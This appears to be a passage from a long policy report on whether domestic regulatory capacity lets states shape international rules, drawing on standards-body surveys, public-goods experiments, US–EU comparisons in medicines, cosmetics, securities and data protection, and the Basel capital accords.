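| Very often or always | +3.3 |

Among 100 European and 100 American firms, about ten more of the European firms would take part at least often. Firms that received information sooner also took part more, as the complementarity theory implies.

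The regression can't show that national standards bodies caused the gap. Its variable for being European picks up every difference between the two sides of the Atlantic, and only one of the five countries has a fragmented system. The regression may also understate the effect of national bodies. If a well-organised body is better at recruiting experts, past committee service is partly a result of good organisation, and controlling for it removes some of the benefit from the estimate.

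Voting is another possible explanation, because each country has one vote in the final ballot at ISO and IEC, and European countries together can easily outvote the United States, however well or badly their standards bodies work. But voting doesn't explain why European firms heard about new standards earlier. More than 11% of them usually heard at the preliminary planning stage, compared with under 7% of American firms. By the public enquiry, the last stage at which a firm can still influence the technical content, 83% of European firms knew about a new standard and fewer than 70% of American firms did.

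### Why competition at home weakened American firms

American standards bodies compete partly over money, because several dozen large organisations and several hundred specialised ones, including some 300 trade associations, depend on selling their own standards. A firm that wants to get all the news from ISO has to join several of them, and American firms often complained about the fees. A European national body, by contrast, exists to produce a single national standard, so it already has a procedure for settling disagreements between its firms.

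ISO's procedures make it hard to act on information that arrives late. A committee decides the scope of a standard first and the details later, and it doesn't reopen a completed stage unless members reject the whole draft. Consensus means no sustained opposition remains, and an objection counts only if it comes with a technical reason. If American firms object to different things, the other delegations can't tell whether accepting one objection would satisfy the United States.

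The firms' answers about whom they ask for help fit this account. Of the European firms, 16% often asked their national standards body to act for them, while 3% of American firms often asked ANSI, the American member of ISO. Only 1.6% of European firms often asked their government, and 0.2% of American firms often asked the Department of Commerce. Diplomatic pressure was evidently not a normal way to change a standard for steel or rubber. That may be a poor guide to AI, where governments have taken much more interest in the committees' work.

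American firms couldn't solve the problem by ignoring ISO, because large developing countries such as India and Brazil were increasingly basing regulations on international standards, which exporters then had to meet.

The survey supports the idea that domestic organisation gives a state's firms influence, but it provides little evidence about domestic law. Most rich countries have private national standards bodies, and the regression has no variable for how strict a country's rules are or whether anyone enforces them. The survey also covered only manufacturing, was conducted once, more than twenty years ago, and relied on firms to judge their own success. A stronger test would compare the published standards with what each side had wanted at the start.

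### The reversal in accounting

If Europeans did better only because of a general European advantage, they should do better in every field. Büthe and Mattli tested this with a second survey, on accounting. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) is a private body in London whose rules for company accounts apply in more than a hundred countries. For *Assessing the IASB* (2008), Büthe and Mattli surveyed 749 finance executives, each from a different company listed in the United States, Germany, France or the United Kingdom. They sampled 600 to 800 firms in each country, with larger firms more likely to be chosen, and more than 20% replied.

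This time the Americans were more positive about the process:

| Share of finance executives who… | American | European |
|---|---|---|
| rate the IASB's procedures good or very good | 88% | 65% |
| rate its accountability good or very good | 75% | 38% |
| find comment letters effective | 93% | 51% |
| find testimony at public hearings effective | 89% | 40% |
| usually hear of a new standard while the IASB is first drafting it | 13% | 21% |
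| usually know of it by the time the draft is open for comment | 56% | 67% |
| want standards set internationally first | 58% | 76% |

Büthe and Mattli argue in The Regulatory Review's *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* that the reversal occurs because American institutions provide early information and a single voice in finance but not in products, while the opposite is true of European institutions. The United States has had a single accounting standards body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, since 1973. The abstract of *The Politics of Setting Standards for Financial Reporting* describes a close institutional fit between that body and the IASB, and raises the question of whether Europe's fragmented accounting governance prevented European interests from being combined.

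The bottom half of the table fits this explanation less well. European executives heard about new standards earlier, which should have been an advantage, but they were much less likely to think their comments had any effect. Either a single voice matters more than early news, or something else explains the ratings. The difference may be that the rules already bound the Europeans. Between 84% and 100% of the firms in each European country used the IASB's standards, compared with 18% of the American firms. Companies that must follow a rule probably track its progress more closely and judge its makers more harshly.

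The American figures on effectiveness also come from a small group, because Büthe and Mattli counted only people who had used the method in question. Of the 120 American executives who said how often they tried to influence the IASB, 28% never had, so each figure comes from about 86 people at most.

American accounting also had features that the product standards lacked. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, can require listed companies to follow particular accounting rules, and at the time it was deciding whether American companies should move to the IASB's. American accountants therefore had a single voice, an enforceable rule behind them and a large capital market that the IASB hoped to win over. The reversal is consistent with both Bach and Newman's regulatory capacity and complementarity. The product survey distinguishes better between these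 explanations because its firms mostly dealt with voluntary standards.

### Counting committee posts

China barely figured in standard-setting when Büthe and Mattli did their first survey. Barrett (2024), in *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition*, measured its rise by using annual reports and archived web pages to count the posts it held. At ISO, China held a combined 21 secretariats (which run committees) and convenorships (which lead working groups) in 1998 and 373 in 2023, the third-largest number. It took part in 465 ISO committees and subcommittees in 2005 and 763 in 2024, more than any major Western country.

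The change was smaller at IEC, where China's secretariats increased from six in 2012 to 15 in 2024. Germany had 38 and the United States 27. OECD members still held 84% of ISO's leadership posts in 2023, so China has not displaced rich countries in general. The share held by all other countries had reached only 4.5%, excluding China.

China's system could have helped it take a single position in international standards bodies. One state agency, the Standardization Administration of China, coordinates strategy, approves projects and represents the country at both ISO and IEC, according to Clingendael, a Dutch research institute. That fits the complementarity theory. But Barrett also found that countries with more patents in force held more posts, and he attributes China's rise mainly to its growing economy and technological output. Germany and other European countries held more posts than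 expected from their level of innovation. Good organisation might explain this, but so might the seats that founding members have kept for decades.

Barrett compares counts without a regression to separate these causes, and he didn't measure domestic regulation, so his figures can't show whether China's laws contributed to its rise. He also warns that holding a post isn't the same as having influence, since a small, well-prepared delegation can achieve more than a large one. Iran added 149 committee memberships between 2017 and 2024, the largest increase of any country, and Barrett could find no clear reason for it. The nationality of a post can also mislead, because a multinational company could pay for experts who represent six different countries.

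### Games in which one player acts first

Surveys of firms can't show whether other governments follow a state because it bound itself first. Economists study a simplified version of that question with public-goods games, in which each player receives some money and can keep it or contribute it to something that benefits the whole group. Each player earns the most by keeping the money, but the group earns the most if everyone contributes. To study leadership, researchers have one player contribute first, in view of the others.

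Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund (2007), in *Leading-by-example and signaling in voluntary contribution games*, ran a two-player game with 192 undergraduates at the University of Nottingham, each assigned to be a leader or a follower. A player could take 40 pence or choose an option that paid both players the same amount, which was 0, 30 or 60 pence with equal probability. The interesting case is 30 pence, where contributing costs the contributor a net 10 pence and gives the partner 30. Both players then get 60 pence if they both contribute, and 40 pence if neither does.

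The researchers tested four versions of the game. Sessions differed in whether the follower saw the leader's choice and in whether both players or only the leader knew the value of contributing. Each session had 18 rounds, and players changed partners after every round, which left them little chance to build a reputation.

When only the leader knew the value, making the leader's choice visible raised total contributions by about 50%. Followers contributed 81% of the time when they saw the leader contribute, and held back 92% of the time when they saw the leader hold back. Leaders evidently expected this. When the value was 30 pence, 75% of them contributed if the follower could see their choice, compared with 15% if the follower couldn't. Both players earned more as a result.

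When both players knew the value, visible leadership made no significant difference to total contributions. When the value was 30 pence, followers matched a leader's contribution only a third of the time. That was just enough for the leader to break even, since a one-in-three chance of gaining 30 pence is worth the 10 pence that contributing costs. Few leaders contributed, and followers never did when the leader had not.

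Leadership in this game worked by conveying information. Potters and colleagues give the example of a country that commits first to an environmental agreement. By analogy, a government that knows more than others about AI risks could persuade them by accepting a burdensome rule itself, since it would have little reason to do so if the risks were trivial. A government with no special knowledge would persuade nobody. On this reading, expertise is the part of regulatory capacity that matters, and the burden on the leader makes its message believable even if it has no power to punish others.

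### Larger groups and the power to exclude

Other experiments do find an effect when everyone knows the payoffs. Eisenkopf and Kölpin (2021), in *Leading-by-Example*, pooled the original data from 14 studies, 11 of which compared groups with and without a leader. Across the 369 groups in those 11 studies, people without a leader contributed an average of 38% of what they had to spend, and having a leader raised this by 11 to 13 percentage points. Unlike the students in Nottingham, these players stayed in the same group for 10 to 20 rounds, so they had time to reward and punish one another. Governments also deal with each other repeatedly, so these games match their situation more closely in that respect.

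Leaders contributed about 60% of their money and followers 48%, so leaders earned less than their followers. Even so, while contributions fell over time in most groups, leaders' contributions fell no faster than followers'.

Eisenkopf and Kölpin also found that the benefit of having a leader shrank as groups grew. Their simplest estimate implies a gain of about 17 percentage points in groups of three, 11 in groups of four and almost none in groups of six. The last figure is uncertain because only two of the 11 studies used groups of six. Larger groups also contributed more overall, with or without a leader. If the pattern holds beyond the laboratory, leading by example would work best among a few governments and poorly in a body with dozens of members.

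In the experiments described so far, a leader could only set an example. *Leading by example with and without exclusion power in voluntary contribution experiments* (Güth, Levati, Sutter and van der Heijden, 2007) included a version in which the leader could also punish members by excluding them from the group. Groups of four played 16 rounds, and each member received 25 tokens per round. Every token contributed paid 0.4 tokens to each member, so it cost the contributor 0.6 tokens on balance but earned the group 1.6.

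Groups contributed more when they had a leader, and more still when the leader could exclude people. The power to exclude resembles a government's power to keep companies out of its market, so the result supports Bach and Newman's view that sanctions increase influence. But leaders without that power also raised contributions, which counts against the stronger claim that influence requires it. When groups could choose whether to have a leader, only a minority managed to install one, although groups with leaders did much better. Other states may likewise not accept a state that offers to lead.

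### Whether voters want reciprocity

Governments also answer to voters, whom these games leave out. In *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (2014), the political scientists Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz surveyed people in the United States and 25 other countries about climate policy. They found little support for making cuts in fossil fuel use depend on whether other countries did the same. People were much more willing to pressure polluting countries with economic sanctions or public criticism, especially if those countries were breaking a treaty.

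Given these attitudes, voters in a state that regulates first may keep supporting the policy even if other states are slow to act, but foreign voters may not demand a similar policy just because that state went ahead. People gave special weight to treaty violations, which suggests that an international commitment can make punishment easier to justify. However, people who endorse sanctions in a survey do not have to pay the higher prices that sanctions cause. Attitudes to climate change, which people had debated for decades by 2014, may also be firmer than attitudes to AI model testing.

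### From students to governments

The Nottingham students earned £11.52 on average for less than an hour's work, and each represented only themselves. A government's negotiators have much more at stake and must satisfy ministries, legislatures and companies that disagree with each other. Experimenters also tell players how contributions turn into money, or at least what the possible values are, whereas governments don't know how much a given AI rule would improve safety.

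Eisenkopf and Kölpin included only experiments that picked some leaders at random. Leaders and followers are otherwise alike in these experiments, so researchers can attribute any change in the followers' behaviour to leadership itself. Governments, however, choose whether to go first. Those that do may already expect others to follow, or may have companies that would benefit from a stricter rule, so their success could reflect those advantages rather than leadership.

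A public-goods game also leaves out the advantage that members of a standards committee gain by moving first, because a leader who contributes in such a game lets others benefit for free. Agreeing on how to test an AI model for dangerous abilities is mainly a coordination problem, like the one a standards committee faces. Delaying a profitable release to run the tests is more like a public-goods game, because the developer loses money while everyone else is protected.

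The experiments also don't test credibility. Followers can see the leader's contribution and know it can't be withdrawn, so they have no reason to doubt it, whereas a legislature can amend a law, postpone it or leave it unenforced after other countries have adjusted to it. To test the claim about credible rules directly, researchers would need to let some leaders withdraw their contributions after the followers had chosen, tell the followers how likely that was, and measure how likely it had to be before they stopped following.

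## Matched comparisons: securities, personal data, medicines and cosmetics

Bach and Newman compared industries in the United States and the EU, whose economies are broadly similar in size but whose regulators differ in strength from one industry to the next. If market size alone decides whose rules spread, the outcome should change only when the markets do, but if domestic regulation also matters, the outcome should also vary with the strength of the regulators.

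The comparisons began in 2005 with securities (shares, bonds and similar investments) and personal data. *Governing Lipitor and Listerine* (2008) added medicines and cosmetics.

| Industry | Size of the two markets | Stronger regulator | Whose rules spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | Share of world sales in 1990: EU 37.8%, US 31.1%. In 2003: EU 27.8%, US 49.1% | US, until Europe caught up | American until the 1990s, then both |
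| Cosmetics | Share of world sales in 2006: Western Europe 29%, North America 21% | EU | European |
| Securities | US market 4.7 times five major European markets combined in 1983, about twice in 1991, 2.4 times in 2001 | US, until Europe caught up | American until the late 1990s, then both |
| Personal data | US online sales to consumers more than five times Europe's in 2000 | EU | European |

The American and European markets match only loosely in size. They were closest in cosmetics and in medicines in 1990, with Europe somewhat ahead in both. In securities and online commerce, the American market was much larger. If size decided the outcome, the United States should have won both of these cases, and its influence in securities should have faded as its lead shrank.

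### Medicines and cosmetics

In medicines, the United States had the stronger regulator. In 1938 Congress put the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in charge of drug safety, and companies need its approval before they can sell a new drug. Foreign manufacturers had to pass the same tests as American ones, and FDA inspectors visited their factories. Britain and Germany still relied on voluntary, industry-run reporting in the early 1960s, when thalidomide, a German drug for morning sickness, harmed more than 8,000 infants worldwide. The FDA had refused to approve it. Britain and Germany then began moving towards the American system.

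Over the next decades the American market grew while American dominance weakened, the opposite of what we would expect if market size explained dominance. Bach and Newman credit European reforms. The European Community had required formal drug regulation since 1965, but each member state ran its own system. In 1993 a directive gave a European committee authority over innovative drugs and created what is now the European Medicines Agency. In the same period the FDA joined European and Japanese regulators in the International Conference on Harmonization, which wrote common testing guidelines and a common format for applications. The FDA also copied the European practice of charging companies for reviews.

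The dates only partly fit this explanation. The conference began in 1991, two years before the directive, although a committee of European regulators had existed since 1983. The FDA also had a domestic reason to cooperate. The average time to develop a drug in the United States had risen from 8.1 years in the 1960s to 14.2 in the 1980s, and American companies complained that slow approvals hurt them against foreign competitors. That pressure might have led the FDA to cooperate even if European regulators had stayed weak.

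In cosmetics the positions were reversed. The 1938 law required cosmetics to be safe but, except for colourings, gave the FDA no power to approve them before sale. In 1976 the industry's trade association set up a voluntary review of ingredients. The same year, the European Community adopted a directive with lists of permitted, restricted and banned ingredients. It later added a scientific committee to assess them, and an amendment in 2003 doubled the banned list to nearly a thousand substances. Other governments borrowed from the European rules between the late 1990s and 2007:

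| Who borrowed | When | What they adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina, Brazil, Paraguay and Uruguay | Late 1990s | The European definition of cosmetics and a system of ingredient lists |
| Japan | 2001 | A reform that moved its law towards the European model |
| The ten members of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian regional bloc | 2003 | The EU's ingredient lists, copied into binding rules |
| California | 2006 | A strict law inspired by European rules |
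| China | 2007 | Bans on many substances from the EU's banned list |

Many American companies also found it cheaper to use one formula everywhere. When some kept using phthalates, chemicals that the EU had banned from cosmetics, American campaigners publicised the ban. Revlon, Estée Lauder and L'Oréal then dropped phthalates in the United States, although the FDA maintained that there was no evidence of harm.

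Cosmetics is weaker evidence against the market-size explanation than it first appears, because Europe had the larger market. The EU also had little competition, since governments that wanted a list of banned ingredients could copy its detailed one, while the United States had no comparable list. The EU sent experts to help ASEAN draft its directive, then trained officials from ASEAN countries. In Southeast Asia, the EU seems to have relied more on expertise and a ready-made text than on threats.

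Apart from one cosmetics example, the transatlantic comparison leaves out smaller markets. When the main cosmetics regulators set up a forum in 2007, they included Canada, which has a minor cosmetics market but a long tradition of regulating it. They left out Brazil and China, which had the third and seventh largest national markets but young regulators. Canada's regulatory experience may explain its inclusion, but its membership doesn't show that it had any influence.

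### Securities

Insider trading means buying or selling shares using confidential information that the trader has a duty not to exploit. In 1980, 11 of the 67 countries with stock exchanges had bans on it, and by 1998, 83 of 97 did. The United States had long been the main opponent of the practice, and the countries that adopted bans included financial centres that had previously operated without one. Germany did not ban it until 1994, partly because its companies owned large stakes in one another, which made a ban hard to apply.

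In the early 1980s, Swiss banking secrecy obstructed the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in its two largest insider-trading cases. The SEC publicly considered a rule under which anyone who traded in American markets would give up the protection of foreign secrecy laws. With that possible rule as a threat, it negotiated agreements with foreign regulators to share information and help with enforcement. By 2001, more than 250 such agreements were in force worldwide, and the SEC was party to about fifty.

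The United States exported its insider-trading rules most actively between 1983 and 1991, when its lead in market size was shrinking fastest. Bach and Newman take this as evidence against the view that market size explains influence. But influence may lag behind size, in which case governments in the 1990s were still responding to American dominance in the early 1980s. Even at its relative low point, the American market was also larger than the five European ones combined. The count of insider-trading bans is limited as evidence too, because some of the bans may not be enforced.

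Europe's later gains are harder to explain by market size. In the early 1990s American regulators rejected a European proposal on how much capital securities firms should hold. EU law then required every member state to have an independent securities regulator, which all of them had once Germany completed its reforms in 1994, and these agencies began to coordinate. In 2002 the EU required a single regulator to supervise each financial group as a whole, and allowed a foreign regulator to do so only if its standards were equivalent. American regulators didn't qualify, and they revised their rules under pressure from American financial firms. Europe also won exemptions for its companies from parts of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an American law on corporate accounting and auditing. Of the four industries, securities comes closest to a controlled comparison, because the relative size of the two markets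 had barely changed since the late 1990s while European regulators had become much stronger.

### Personal data and the adequacy test

Germany, France and several other European countries passed general data protection laws in the 1970s and created independent agencies to enforce them. The United States restricted how the government could use personal data but left companies largely to regulate themselves. Several federal bodies claimed some authority over privacy but hardly coordinated with one another.

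In 1995 an EU directive required all member states to adopt comprehensive data protection laws and barred companies from sending personal data to countries without an "adequate" level of protection. A group of national regulators examined foreign laws and advised the European Commission, which could then recognise a country's protection as adequate. Recognition let data flow there without further safeguards. If a foreign government's laws fell short, its companies would find it harder to handle European customers' data.

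The drafters of Canada's privacy law were keen to win a favourable decision from the European Commission, according to James Rule, whom Mahieu, Asghari and colleagues (2021) cite in *Measuring the Brussels Effect through Access Requests*. Canada passed the law in 2000, and the Commission recognised it in December 2001. European regulators judged Australia's law too lenient. By Bach and Newman's count, nearly thirty countries on five continents had followed the European model by 2004, including seven that had previously taken the American approach, among them Japan, Canada and Australia.

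The United States kept its own system but made a concession in the Safe Harbor agreement, which let American companies receive European data if they promised to follow EU rules. Nearly 600 had signed up by 2004. The EU has since shown that it will put such arrangements at risk. In 2020 its Court of Justice struck down Privacy Shield, a later agreement of the same kind, because American law didn't give Europeans' data equivalent protection. The Commission approved a replacement in 2023.

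Laws can also resemble each other without EU pressure. The OECD published privacy guidelines in 1980, and the Council of Europe opened a data protection treaty the following year, so some governments may have drawn on the same principles as the EU. An article in E-International Relations argues that convergence doesn't prove a Brussels effect unless market pressure caused it. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, report that 28 of 33 privacy laws examined in a 2012 study limited data exports, as the EU's did. They add that some countries adopted stronger clauses than trade with the EU required, partly because the idea that privacy is a human right had spread. That idea gave governments a reason to copy such laws that had little to do with access to European customers.

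The United States did prevail on one kind of personal data. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it demanded detailed records on passengers flying into the country, which conflicted with European privacy law. The United States had weak privacy regulators but strong border officials, and it threatened to deny landing rights to airlines that refused and to fine them $6,000 per passenger. The EU gave way on much of the demand but won limits on what airlines handed over. It objected, for example, to sharing meal preferences, which can reveal a passenger's religion.

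### Did companies apply the GDPR worldwide?

In 2016 the EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive and began to apply in May 2018. It kept most of the old principles and the adequacy test but gave regulators stronger powers. Věra Jourová, then the EU's justice commissioner, said, "We want to set the global standard," as quoted in ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), a critical think tank report.

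Bach and Newman had thought it unlikely that multinational companies would keep one standard for Americans and another for everyone else. Early measurements gave this some support. In the run-up to the GDPR, Mahieu and colleagues had people in Canada and the EU ask 35 airlines and social media companies for copies of their personal data. They compared the responses with those in similar studies from 2013. Companies had become better at answering Canadians, although Canada's federal law hadn't changed. Since the GDPR's requirements were close to the old directive's, the researchers attribute the improvement mainly to the expectation of tougher enforcement. This directly supports the idea that credibility matters more than the text of a law. But other things changed in those five years, including public concern about privacy, and the study had no group of companies that the GDPR couldn't have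 affected.

Christian Peukert and colleagues found that websites outside the EU also cut their connections to other companies, even for visitors outside the EU. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a review of such research, reports that American users received 46.7% fewer cookies, a smaller fall than for Europeans.

Studies of what companies promise their users suggest the opposite. For *Cost-Based California Effects*, the legal scholar Jens Frankenreiter collected weekly copies of the privacy policies of 693 websites from late 2017 to October 2019. He also checked a sample of 150 American and 96 European sites by hand against nine requirements of the GDPR, such as the right to have one's data erased. Between April and October 2018, the average number of requirements met by the European sites rose from 1.6 to 6.1. By October, the American sites met an average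 of 3.0 for European users and 1.2 for American users. Of the 150 American sites, 10 met more than half of the requirements for Americans, and 58 gave Europeans better terms.

He then tested whether cost explained why some companies treated everyone alike. If running two systems is expensive, small sites should be the most likely to have a single policy, because they have fewer users to spread the cost over. But among the 70 American sites that had strengthened their policies, larger sites were more likely to extend the protections to Americans, and the share of visitors from the EU made no significant difference. Dating and adult sites were also more likely to do so, presumably because their customers care more about privacy. These companies may have been following their customers' wishes, or trying to head off regulation at home, rather than saving money. However, privacy policies are only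 promises, so Frankenreiter could have missed changes in practice. A site could have removed trackers for everyone, as Peukert's team found, while reserving the right of erasure for Europeans.

Some of the GDPR's effects on non-EU users may also have diminished after the first months, according to evidence cited in *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage Behavior* (2024). For *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026), Yu, Yin and Zimmeck visited the same 525 popular websites from ten countries in January 2025. Visitors in Germany and Spain encountered about half as many trackers as visitors elsewhere. Of the 420 sites whose cookie banners they could compare, 119 showed one in all ten countries, 97 showed none anywhere, and 68 showed one only in Germany and Spain. They describe this as a moderate Brussels effect but say that EU law works mainly as a "Brussels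 shield" that protects people in Europe. AI companies draw similar distinctions. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* records a separate European privacy policy at OpenAI and a section for Brazilian residents in Anthropic's policy.

Copying a law doesn't guarantee that companies will change. South Korea requires consent before tracking, much as the EU does, but only 1.8% of the most popular sites there showed a cookie banner, while 75.9% connected to at least one tracker. Yu and colleagues see a possible compliance gap in South Korea and argue that privacy laws need active enforcement to work. Their example is Brazil, which has a law similar to the GDPR but a regulator that has so far done little about tracking. Far fewer of the global sites showed a cookie banner in Brazil than in Germany and Spain, but about as many used trackers, which complicates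 the argument a little. Germany and Spain were the only countries Yu and colleagues rated as strong enforcers, and both apply EU law, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of enforcement from the effect of the law.

### How much four cases can show

Bach and Newman acknowledge that their case studies can show that size alone isn't enough but cannot settle how much domestic institutions matter. With so few cases, chance is a serious possibility. If regulatory strength made no difference and each side won half the time, the theory would still fit all four industries one time in sixteen. A researcher who could choose from ten industries would have about an 83% chance of finding at least four that fit. Nothing suggests that Bach and Newman searched in this way, but they chose securities and personal data partly because influence varied so much in both, so they already knew who had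 won.

Bach and Newman also judged each regulator's strength after the outcome was known. They count the FDA's reliance on its own scientists as expertise, but they also blame it for slow approvals. European regulators that hired outside reviewers were quicker, and someone who didn't know which side had led might have scored them higher. Scores also depend on the date chosen. European data protection looks coherent after 1995, but five member states passed privacy laws only because that year's directive required them to. A fairer test would give independent coders each agency's staff, budget and legal powers without telling them whose rules had spread.

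The measure of size is also open to dispute. For personal data, Bach and Newman used online sales and the number of secure web servers, and the United States was far ahead on both. But the EU's restriction on data transfers affected airlines, banks and any other company with European customers or staff. The two sides' whole economies were much closer in size, which makes Europe's success less surprising.

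Regulatory capacity is hardest to separate from strictness, because in all four industries the side with the stronger regulator also had the stricter rules. Bradford's theory treats strictness as a separate condition for influence, and these cases can't show which of the two mattered more. Two disputes offer limited evidence. In the dispute over passenger records, the side with the power to punish demanded less privacy and won a compromise. In the dispute over Sarbanes-Oxley, Europe used its new regulatory capacity to win exemptions from strict rules. Both suggest that a capable regulator can get results without seeking the stricter rule, though both gains were partial.

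### Predictions made in advance

In 2005 Bach and Newman made forecasts, which avoid the problem of hindsight. They expected China's investment in its regulators to turn it into an exporter of rules and standards. Barrett counted a rise in Chinese posts in international standards bodies, which fits this forecast, although he attributes the rise mainly to China's economy and technology. Bach and Newman also thought it might be only a matter of time before the United States adopted comprehensive privacy rules, formally or informally. In early 2026 Americans still depended on state laws such as California's, which lets websites track people until they object. Most of the American sites in Frankenreiter's sample had not adopted European standards voluntarily.

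Recent American cosmetics reform is another test of Bach and Newman's theory, which predicts that influence follows domestic reform after a delay. In December 2022 Congress passed the Modernization of Cosmetics Regulation Act, the largest change to American cosmetics law since 1938. The FDA can now order recalls, and companies must register their factories, report serious injuries and keep evidence that their products are safe. But the Act gave other governments little to copy, because it created neither approval before sale nor a list of banned ingredients on the European scale. If the theory is right, American influence over cosmetics rules should grow modestly in the coming years. If it doesn't, the reason may be that the Act gave the FDA enforcement powers without creating rules worth copying.

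## Case history: bank capital rules at the Basel Committee

Central banks and bank supervisors have negotiated capital rules in the same committee since the 1980s. Researchers can therefore follow the same powers through three rounds of bargaining as their domestic rules changed, which a comparison between industries doesn't allow.

The central bank governors of the Group of Ten rich countries created the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in 1974 to help supervisors work together. Earlier that year, the collapse of Herstatt, a West German bank, had left banks in other countries with unpaid trades. The committee meets at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel, Switzerland, and its members now come from 28 jurisdictions. They decide by consensus, and their agreements have legal force only in jurisdictions that enact them.

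In that respect, the Committee's accords resemble AI summit declarations. But its members have much more power than most AI safety institutes, because a bank supervisor can usually restrict a bank's business or withdraw its licence.

### Capital ratios

Capital is money that a bank has raised from its shareholders or kept from past profits. The bank doesn't have to repay it, so losses use up capital before they reach depositors. A capital ratio divides a bank's capital by its assets, usually after giving risky assets more weight than safe ones. This is how the first Basel accord would treat a small bank with €100 million of assets:

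| Asset | Amount | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | €20m | 0% | €0 |
| Home mortgages | €40m | 50% | €20m |
| Loans to companies | €40m | 100% | €40m |
| Total | €100m | | €60m |

The accord set a minimum of 8%, so this bank needs €4.8 million of capital. If it has €5 million, its ratio is 8.3%. If companies then default on €1 million of loans, its capital falls to €4 million and its risk-weighted assets fall to €59 million. Its ratio drops to 6.8%, so it has to raise more capital or lend less.

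A competitor in a country with a 4% minimum could make the same loans with €2.4 million of capital. Its shareholders would put up half as much, so it could charge less or earn a higher return. A supervisor who raises the minimum alone therefore makes domestic banks safer but may cause them to lose business to foreign ones. The political scientist Ethan Kapstein called this the regulator's dilemma.

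### Basel I: from Congress to a common minimum

American regulators were badly placed to lead at the start of the 1980s. In 1981 the Federal Reserve (the US central bank, or Fed) and the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, set one group of minimum capital ratios. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, set another. The Fed and the Comptroller set no numerical minimum for the 17 largest banks. In 1983 a federal appeals court set aside the Comptroller's order for a small Texas bank to hold more capital.

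In August 1982, Mexico announced that it couldn't pay its debts. The largest American banks had lent heavily across Latin America, and when the U.S. government asked Congress for more money for the International Monetary Fund, many members saw it as a rescue for those banks. Congress approved the money, but it also passed the International Lending Supervision Act of 1983, which ordered regulators to set minimum capital levels and gave them clear authority to enforce them. The Act also told American officials to encourage other major banking countries to strengthen their banks' capital. By 1985, all three federal banking agencies applied the same minimum, including to the largest banks.

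Paul Volcker, then the Fed's chairman, pressed other central banks for common standards from 1984, but the Committee made slow progress because its members disagreed about what counted as capital. West Germany wanted a narrow definition close to shareholders' money. Japanese banks held little of that but had large gains on their shares in other companies.

In January 1987 the American agencies and the Bank of England announced a joint proposal without waiting for the rest of the Committee. Foreign banks had reason to fear that the two countries would apply the proposal to them, since the Bank of England authorised foreign banks in London and the Fed reviewed foreign banks' applications to buy American ones. Japan reached an agreement with the two countries later that year. The Committee published a draft in December 1987 and the final accord, later known as Basel I, in July 1988. Banks had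 until the end of 1992 to reach a capital ratio of 8%.

Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors argue in *Redistributive Cooperation* (1998) that the accord shifted costs onto foreign banks, mainly Japanese ones. American voters wanted safer banks, but the banks didn't want to pay for it. An international rule let politicians satisfy voters while protecting American banks from cheaper competitors. On this reading, the United States and Britain succeeded because they could remove the status quo as an option, which is a version of the reversion-point argument. Bach and Newman place Oatley and Nabors among the scholars who trace a country's influence to its share of a particular industry rather than the size of its economy.

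Kapstein's *Resolving the Regulator's Dilemma* (1989) and David Andrew Singer's *Capital Rules* (2004) start from the domestic pressures on regulators. Singer argues that regulators need to keep both bank failures and complaints about lost business low enough that legislators don't intervene. When a shock to confidence coincides with strong foreign competition, no domestic rule can do both, so regulators look for an international one. This would explain why American and British regulators wanted an accord while Japanese regulators, whose banks were stable and expanding, did not.

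The two readings mostly answer different questions. Singer explains why the United States asked for a common rule, and Oatley and Nabors explain why others accepted it. They differ more on what domestic law contributed. New York and London were already the leading financial centres in 1981, when American regulators couldn't agree on a capital ratio among themselves. By 1987 the regulators had a legal mandate and a common position, but American banks had lost ground to Japanese ones in international lending. American influence should therefore have been falling if it depended only on the banks' market share. Market power could still explain that influence if it came from foreign banks' need for access to New York, which hadn't gone away.

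Domestic authority was not enough by itself, since American regulators had it for more than three years before the deal with Britain broke the deadlock. British supervision mattered too. Newman and Posner describe oversight in British financial markets as fragmented and self-regulatory until the early 1990s, but the Bank of England alone supervised banks.

The accord also departed from the United States' domestic rule, which compared capital with total assets, without risk weights. It adopted risk weights of the kind that the Bank of England had used since 1980. Japan won permission for its banks to count 45% of the unrealised gains on their shareholdings towards part of the requirement. While Japanese share prices were high, that concession removed much of the burden that Oatley and Nabors say the accord was meant to impose.

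### Basel II: the Americans' text and the Americans' doubts

Under Basel I, a loan to a sound multinational company required as much capital as a loan to a struggling one. Banks responded by selling safer loans, which tied up more capital than the banks thought necessary, and keeping riskier ones. Large American banks had been building statistical models of their own losses, and the Fed wanted the next accord to let the best of these banks use their models to set their minimum capital.

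The Committee began consulting in 1999 and published Basel II in June 2004. Basel II let banks use fixed weights linked to credit ratings or their own estimates, in a basic or an advanced version. In the example above, a bank whose models gave a risk weight of 20% for its mortgages and 50% for its company loans would have €28 million of risk-weighted assets instead of €60 million. Its minimum capital would fall from €4.8 million to €2.24 million.

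During the talks, the American agencies disagreed with one another. The Comptroller, John Hawke, complained publicly about the text's complexity, and the FDIC worried that capital would fall too far. The Fed announced in 2003 that the United States would require only about ten of its largest banks to adopt the new accord, and only in the advanced version. That year, members of the House of Representatives introduced a bill to make the agencies agree on a common position, under the Treasury's leadership, before negotiating in Basel. It was an unusually explicit attempt to write regulatory coherence into law, but it didn't pass.

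This division appears to have done little harm to US interests in the text. The text's centrepiece was the use of banks' own models, which was the Fed's main aim. In October 2003, while Hawke was refusing to commit himself in advance, the Committee agreed to require capital only against unexpected losses, a change that American banks had sought. Visible doubts in Washington probably helped, as the two-level bargaining theory predicts.

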